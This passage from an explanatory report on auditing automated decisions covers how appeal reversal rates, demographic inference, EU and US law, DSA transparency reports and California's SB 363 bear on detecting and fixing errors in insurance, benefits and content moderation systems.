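| Said Group A | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Said Group B | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Didn't answer | 200 | 16 | 8% |

Of the 200 people who didn't answer, 16 were wrongly refused. The difference is largest if those 16 all belong to Group B and the other 184 to Group A. The error rates are then 13.5% (56 ÷ 416) for Group B and 3.4% (20 ÷ 584) for Group A, a gap of 10.0 points. If the 16 all belong to Group A and the 184 to Group B, Group B's rate is 6.8% and Group A's is 8.7%. The operator can't say which group fares worse without assuming something about the people who didn't answer.

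If only 100 people hadn't answered, with eight wrong refusals among them, the gap would be between 1.3 and 7.7 points, always to Group B's disadvantage. Reminders are therefore worth sending. These limits don't include sampling error, which widens the range.

Analysts often estimate a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. They start with the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, then adjust it for the make-up of the neighbourhood. The result is a probability, and treating it as a fact misclassifies some people. Suppose 2,000 refusals concern Group A and 1,000 concern Group B, with true error rates of 5% and 10%. The method labels 1,000 cases as Group B, but 200 of those belong to Group A, and it misses 200 cases that belong to Group B.

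If the mislabelled people are typical of their groups, the measured error rates are 5.5% and 9%, a gap of 3.5 points instead of the true 5. The operator can correct for this if it knows how accurate the labels are. Here, 90% of the A labels and 80% of the B labels are correct, so the true gap is 3.5 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 5 points.

But mislabelled people often aren't typical of their group. Members of Group B who live in mostly Group A neighbourhoods may be richer and find it easier to document their claims. If 2% of their refusals are wrong, compared with 12% for the rest of Group B, Group B's true rate is still 10%. The measured rates are then 4.7% and 10.6%, a gap of 5.9 points, and the correction would make the estimate worse. Asking a random sample of people which group they belong to would show which kind of error the labels produce.

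Names and addresses are even less useful for inferring other characteristics. They reveal almost nothing about disability, and an address gives only the typical income of its area, which can be very different from a household's income.

### The law on using this information

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on ethnic origin and health as special categories, and health data can include disability. Article 9 bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Income data isn't a special category, but the regulation's ordinary rules still cover it. Article 9 probably also applies to ethnicity inferred from names, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data revealing sensitive information indirectly can fall within the special categories.

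The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created a further exception in Article 10(5), which lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This wording covers providers, so an agency that buys its system from a vendor can't assume it has the same permission. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. An operator should check the current text before relying on the exception.

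In the United States, rules on collecting demographic data vary by sector, and some states add their own. In lending, Regulation B generally forbids creditors from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. However, mortgage lenders must collect some of this information for monitoring, and any creditor may ask for it as part of a self-test of its compliance.

What an operator has to prove or disprove also depends on the legal doctrine. Jung and colleagues distinguish two in US law: disparate treatment, which concerns intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which concerns unjustified harm to a protected group whatever the intention. Disparate impact applies only in certain areas, including employment and housing. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority but didn't repeal the underlying statutes. A confidence-band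 audit is more relevant to disparate impact because it measures effects rather than motives.

Few laws require regular testing. Liu notes that New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required annual impact assessments, but its replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops them. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release but doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

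## Responding to an alarm and reporting the results

After an alarm, the operator has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. Restoring last month's model won't fix a database that counted the same reversals twice, and retraining reviewers won't fix a badly written rule.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | Sign that confirms it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records | Some reversals match no decision in the cohort, or match the same one twice | Repair the data and recalculate earlier figures |
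| 2. Review standard | Reviewers give new answers to old appeals | Retrain the reviewers, or change the system if the new standard is right |
| 3. Who appeals | The appeal rate moves, or one representative files many of the appeals | Report those appeals separately and audit similar decisions |
| 4. Case mix | Each kind of case has its usual reversal rate, but their shares have changed | Send the harder cases to human decision |
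| 5. Model or prompt | Replayed cases get different answers, and reviewers prefer the old ones | Restore the earlier version |
| 6. The rule | Errors continue under every model version, and reviewers disagree with one another | Rewrite the rule or drop it |

The early checks take little work, and the later ones depend on them. Matching records may take one database query, while judging a rule takes experts and perhaps several weeks. A case-mix calculation, for example, will be wrong if it includes double-counted reversals.

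When reversals seem to prove that a platform missed its accuracy target, Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most likely explanation. They recommend tracing every reversal to a single decision and reporting the share that can't be traced. If many can't be traced, the operator has a defect to report regardless of its other findings, because it doesn't know which decisions its accuracy figure covers.

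Suppose the alarm goes off for the invented insurer's Rule A (missing documents), which normally has a reversal rate of 20%:

| | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 900 | 306 | 34% |
| Without 50 duplicate entries | 850 | 256 | 30% |
| Also without 50 appeals from one law firm | 800 | 216 | 27% |
| Expected from the new case mix alone | 800 | 176 | 22% |

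The duplicates arose because the software logged some reversals twice, once when the reviewer ruled and again when the insurer paid. To check the review standard, reviewers re-decided 100 old appeals without seeing the earlier results. They changed four decisions, two in each direction, so their standard probably hasn't moved. The law firm won 40 of its 50 appeals. Among the remaining appeals, the share with scanned documents grew from 20% to 28%. Scanned documents have a higher reversal rate than online forms, so this shift explains a rise in the overall reversal rate for these appeals from 20% to 22%.

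That leaves 5 points, more than chance would normally produce with 800 appeals. The excess is all in scanned documents, where reviewers reversed 130 of 224 refusals (58%) instead of the usual 40%. A replay test then shows that the latest update misses signatures on scanned pages. The update caused only 5 of the 14 points, and an insurer that stopped after finding the duplicates would have missed it. All six checks are therefore worth running, even when an early one finds a problem.

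Some decisions can't wait for the checks. If a wrong refusal could delay cancer treatment, for example, the operator should send that rule's refusals to human reviewers on the day of the alarm and investigate afterwards.

### Choosing the remedy

Reviewers sometimes have good reason to change their standard. If the new standard is right, the operator should apply it to initial decisions too. For example, when Social Security's reviewers began to question evidence about obsolete jobs, returning to the old standard would have been the wrong remedy.

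A change in who appeals can expose old mistakes. The law firm's 40 successful appeals account for part of the rise, but some of the refusals they overturned may have been wrong all along, and patients without a lawyer may have received similar ones. The insurer should audit a sample of those patients' refusals.

Having people decide cases requires enough staff. If scanned documents make up 28% of Rule A's 8,000 refusals, staff would have to decide about 2,240 more cases a quarter, or roughly 35 every working day. If there are too few staff, they may accept whatever the system suggests.

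The operator can restore an earlier model only if it still has access to one, and a vendor may have withdrawn the old version. A rule may also have changed since the operator last used that version. A replay test on recent cases with known answers can show whether the old version still works.

Sometimes it is better to abolish a rule than to revise it. KFF reports that Massachusetts made insurers submit prior authorization data in 2025, broken down by type of service. The state then banned prior authorization for many in-network services. These included physical therapy and, for cancer patients, radiology, which had many requests and high approval rates.

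Rulings from outside bodies can help to locate a fault. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, suggest that platforms use them to clarify policies, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and update moderators' training. The article comes from a dispute body and a company that sells moderation software, which both have an interest in the advice. The article also notes that some platforms struggle to trace a decision from start to finish, and a platform that can't do this will learn little from a ruling.

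### Why retraining on appeals can make a system worse

Reversed decisions already include a reviewer's correct answer, but they are a limited source of training data because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, results from selectively checked cases can't be generalised to the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Reviewers reversed 60% of the appealed refusals under the insurer's Rule B (medical need), but the audit found that only 12% of all refusals under that rule were wrong. A model trained on the appeals alone could learn to treat most medical-need refusals as mistakes. In the extreme case, it would approve all 2,000 requests that the old model refused, correcting 240 wrong refusals but creating 1,760 wrong approvals. Nobody would appeal the approvals, so Rule B's reversals would disappear and the update would look like a success.

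Reversals based on new evidence can be misleading training data. Under Rule A, 128 of 160 reversals happened because someone sent in a missing document. If the insurer labelled the original files from those cases "approve" and trained the model on them, the model would learn to approve incomplete applications. Groups that rarely appeal would also contribute few examples, so the model would improve least for them.

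A random audit sample that includes approvals is better training data than reversals are. Reversals coded as original errors still help the operator find the kinds of case that the model gets wrong and audit more of them. The operator should keep a separate sample for testing, since a model tuned on the audit cases will perform better on them than on other cases.

### Reopening decisions that nobody appealed

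Fixing the system doesn't help people it has already refused. Michigan's unemployment agency had to review old decisions after its MiDAS software wrongly accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Of the 22,427 accusations the software had made without human involvement, the agency found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong.

Australia took much longer to act on its appeals. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of benefits. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the ruling in court or apply it to other people, and it kept using the method until late 2019. In May 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A review after the first tribunal rulings could have prevented many of those debts.

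The insurer can use the replay test to choose which refusals to reopen. Suppose the faulty update refused 2,240 requests with scanned documents, and the earlier version would have approved 400 of them. People have already appealed about 40 of those, so reviewers need to read the other 360 or so. They should also check a random sample of the remaining 1,840, in case the earlier version would also have wrongly refused some of them. The insurer should contact the people affected without waiting for them to appeal, since many will have paid for treatment themselves or gone without it.

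### What operators must monitor or publish

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The provider and the organisation using the system (the deployer) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (post-market monitoring).

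The high-risk list covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits and some uses in dispute resolution. It also covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't clearly extend to refusing a treatment. It doesn't cover content moderation.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging and deployer duties. Post-market monitoring is in another chapter, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it presumably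 can't apply to these uses any earlier. The amending law also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

Six months of logs may not be enough, since a ruling from Appeals Centre Europe can come nine months after the original decision. An operator should keep the relevant logs until the last appeal ends, as far as data protection law allows.

The DSA already requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how they decided them, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The harmonised template requires accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall, with an explanation of how the platform calculated them. The largest platforms must break the indicators down by official EU language.

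Very large platforms publish transparency reports under the DSA twice a year, and most other platforms publish them once a year. The first reports on the new template were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaints that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the original decisions at least in part. The reversal rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

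A 2024 US federal regulation required many health insurers to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 by 31 March 2026. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace, whether or not the insurer uses AI. Insurers must post the percentages of requests they approved, refused, and approved after appeal, as well as average and median decision times. They must post the appeal figure only for non-urgent requests.

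### What the published figures leave out

The US rule requires insurers to report percentages but not the counts behind them. An insurer that overturned 90% of appealed refusals might have received ten appeals or 10,000, so outsiders can't calculate its appeal rate or its reversals per decision. KFF points out that an insurer reporting 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers also don't have to break the figures down by service, so outsiders can't adjust for case mix.

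Regulators have started to address some of this. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare published a template for 2027, in which it says it expects counts but still doesn't require them. A proposed rule would require counts and standard denominators, but not a breakdown by service. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they decided using technology such as AI.

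The DSA reports have missing counts too. Maynard found that Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without outcomes. If Google had upheld all the decisions in those complaints, the overall reversal rate would have been 28% instead of 39.1%. If it had reversed all of them, the rate would have been 56%.

The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a platform could base its accuracy figure on complaints, a random audit, or only a description of its methods. If the platform counts every decision that nobody overturned as accurate, appeals can't show that the figure is wrong.

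The DSA also doesn't require platforms to declare an error target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues propose such targets and discuss several objections, including that a platform might choose a very lax target to avoid missing it. They would therefore require the platform to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. A lax target would also be visible in the results, because the platform would have to report more of its tests as uninformative.

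Another objection is that separate targets for every policy, country and language would be a heavy burden. The paper suggests requiring them only where there are enough decisions for the test to be informative. That is sensible, but small languages would then get the least scrutiny.

### Inconsistencies in Instagram's reports

In *From Reports to Reality* (2025; published in a journal in 2026), Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn compared Instagram's first four DSA reports, which predate the new template, with one another and with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. They checked whether the figures within each report add up, match other records, and are comparable over time.

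In the first report, Instagram gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but the listed policy categories added up to only 4.9 million. Instagram included "other violations" in the total without explaining them. Much of the gap may have been spam, which first had its own category in the second report, with 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, the gap was under 150,000.

The number of terminated accounts didn't match the public database:

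| | Instagram's report | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Second report | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third report | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth report | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

Different definitions could explain some of the difference between Instagram's reports and the database, because the reports count terminations and the database counts restrictions. But the database first had fewer cases than the reports and later had more, so an analyst couldn't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

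Instagram's total removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, without an explanation. If Instagram had reversed the same number of removals in both periods, its reversals per removal would have risen more than elevenfold.

The accuracy figures were also hard to compare. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. Without a common definition, these numbers don't show that TikTok's system was better. The inconsistencies are a good reason to check Instagram's records before drawing conclusions from its reversal rate, though they aren't evidence that it moderated badly.

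The new template should make such checks easier, since its categories match those of the database, but Trujillo and colleagues still found faults in consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they studied in the first harmonised reports. X submitted almost no decisions to the database in the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days, so anyone who downloaded the data too early would have had too small a denominator.

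### How targets can discourage reversals

An operator can lower its reversal rate by granting fewer appeals. Suppose a platform tells its reviewers to uphold any removal that they find debatable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Reversed, all correctly | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 25% |
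| Share of removals not overturned | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong removals still standing | 30,000 | 40,000 |

Both published figures improve, although true accuracy is 95% in both periods and 10,000 more users are left with a wrong decision. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a similar incentive, because every error its reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress.

Operators can also reduce the number of appeals. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Many may have been justified, but the platform that decides whether a complaint is unfounded also made the original decision.

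Early settlement makes reversals harder to count, even when it helps users. At the dispute body User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases before the body had to rule, according to Eder and colleagues. If a platform doesn't count these corrections as reversals, its reversal rate will look better than it should. But a platform has less reason to settle if the regulator penalises corrections as heavily as lost cases.

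### California's proposal to fine insurers

California's SB 363 would have fined health insurers for losing too many independent medical reviews, in which outside experts reconsider a refusal. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025) describes the version it considered in July 2025. An insurer with at least ten reviews in a year would break the law if more than 50% of its reviews in either medical or behavioural care ended in a reversal. Each reversal above the threshold would be a separate violation, with fines of at least $25,000 for the first, $50,000 for the second and $500,000 for each one after that.

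In 2023, patients won 72% of the 2,838 cases at California's main health insurance regulator. At that rate, an insurer with 100 reviews in one category would have had 72 reversals, resulting in 22 violations and at least $10,075,000 in fines.

Children Now, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that fines would make insurers more careful about refusing care. It noted that reviewers had overturned 82% of refusals of mental health care for young people in 2020. The bill would also have made insurers report every refusal, which would have supplied the total number of refusals, the denominator missing from public figures.

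Insurers' associations replied that competent doctors often disagree, so a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer acted unreasonably. America's Physician Groups objected that the fines ignored how many requests an organisation had refused in total. Two insurers that each had 12 reversals in 20 reviews would owe the same fine, even if one had refused 1,000 requests and the other 100,000. England's planning ministry avoids this problem by measuring reversals as a share of all of a council's decisions, though that favours councils whose applicants rarely appeal.

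The ten-review minimum was also too low. An insurer that loses 40% of its reviews in the long run would lose more than half of any ten about one time in six. The minimum seems to have applied to both categories together, so a single category could have had fewer than ten reviews.

The bill handled some of the incentives better. Because outside experts would decide the reviews, an insurer couldn't lower its reversal rate by telling its staff to uphold refusals. Conceding after a patient had requested a review would still count as a reversal, but conceding during the insurer's internal appeal would not. This would have given insurers a reason to concede strong cases early, which would have helped patients who appealed but not those who didn't.

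The Senate passed SB 363 by 29 votes to 8. CalMatters' *SB 363* shows that the threshold moved from 50% of reviews to 40% and back during the debate. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, shortly before the legislative session ended, so it did not become law. The governor signed another bill, SB 306. According to the state's medical association, CMA, SB 306 requires insurers to report prior authorization data every year and lets the regulator end the prior authorization requirement for individual services statewide.
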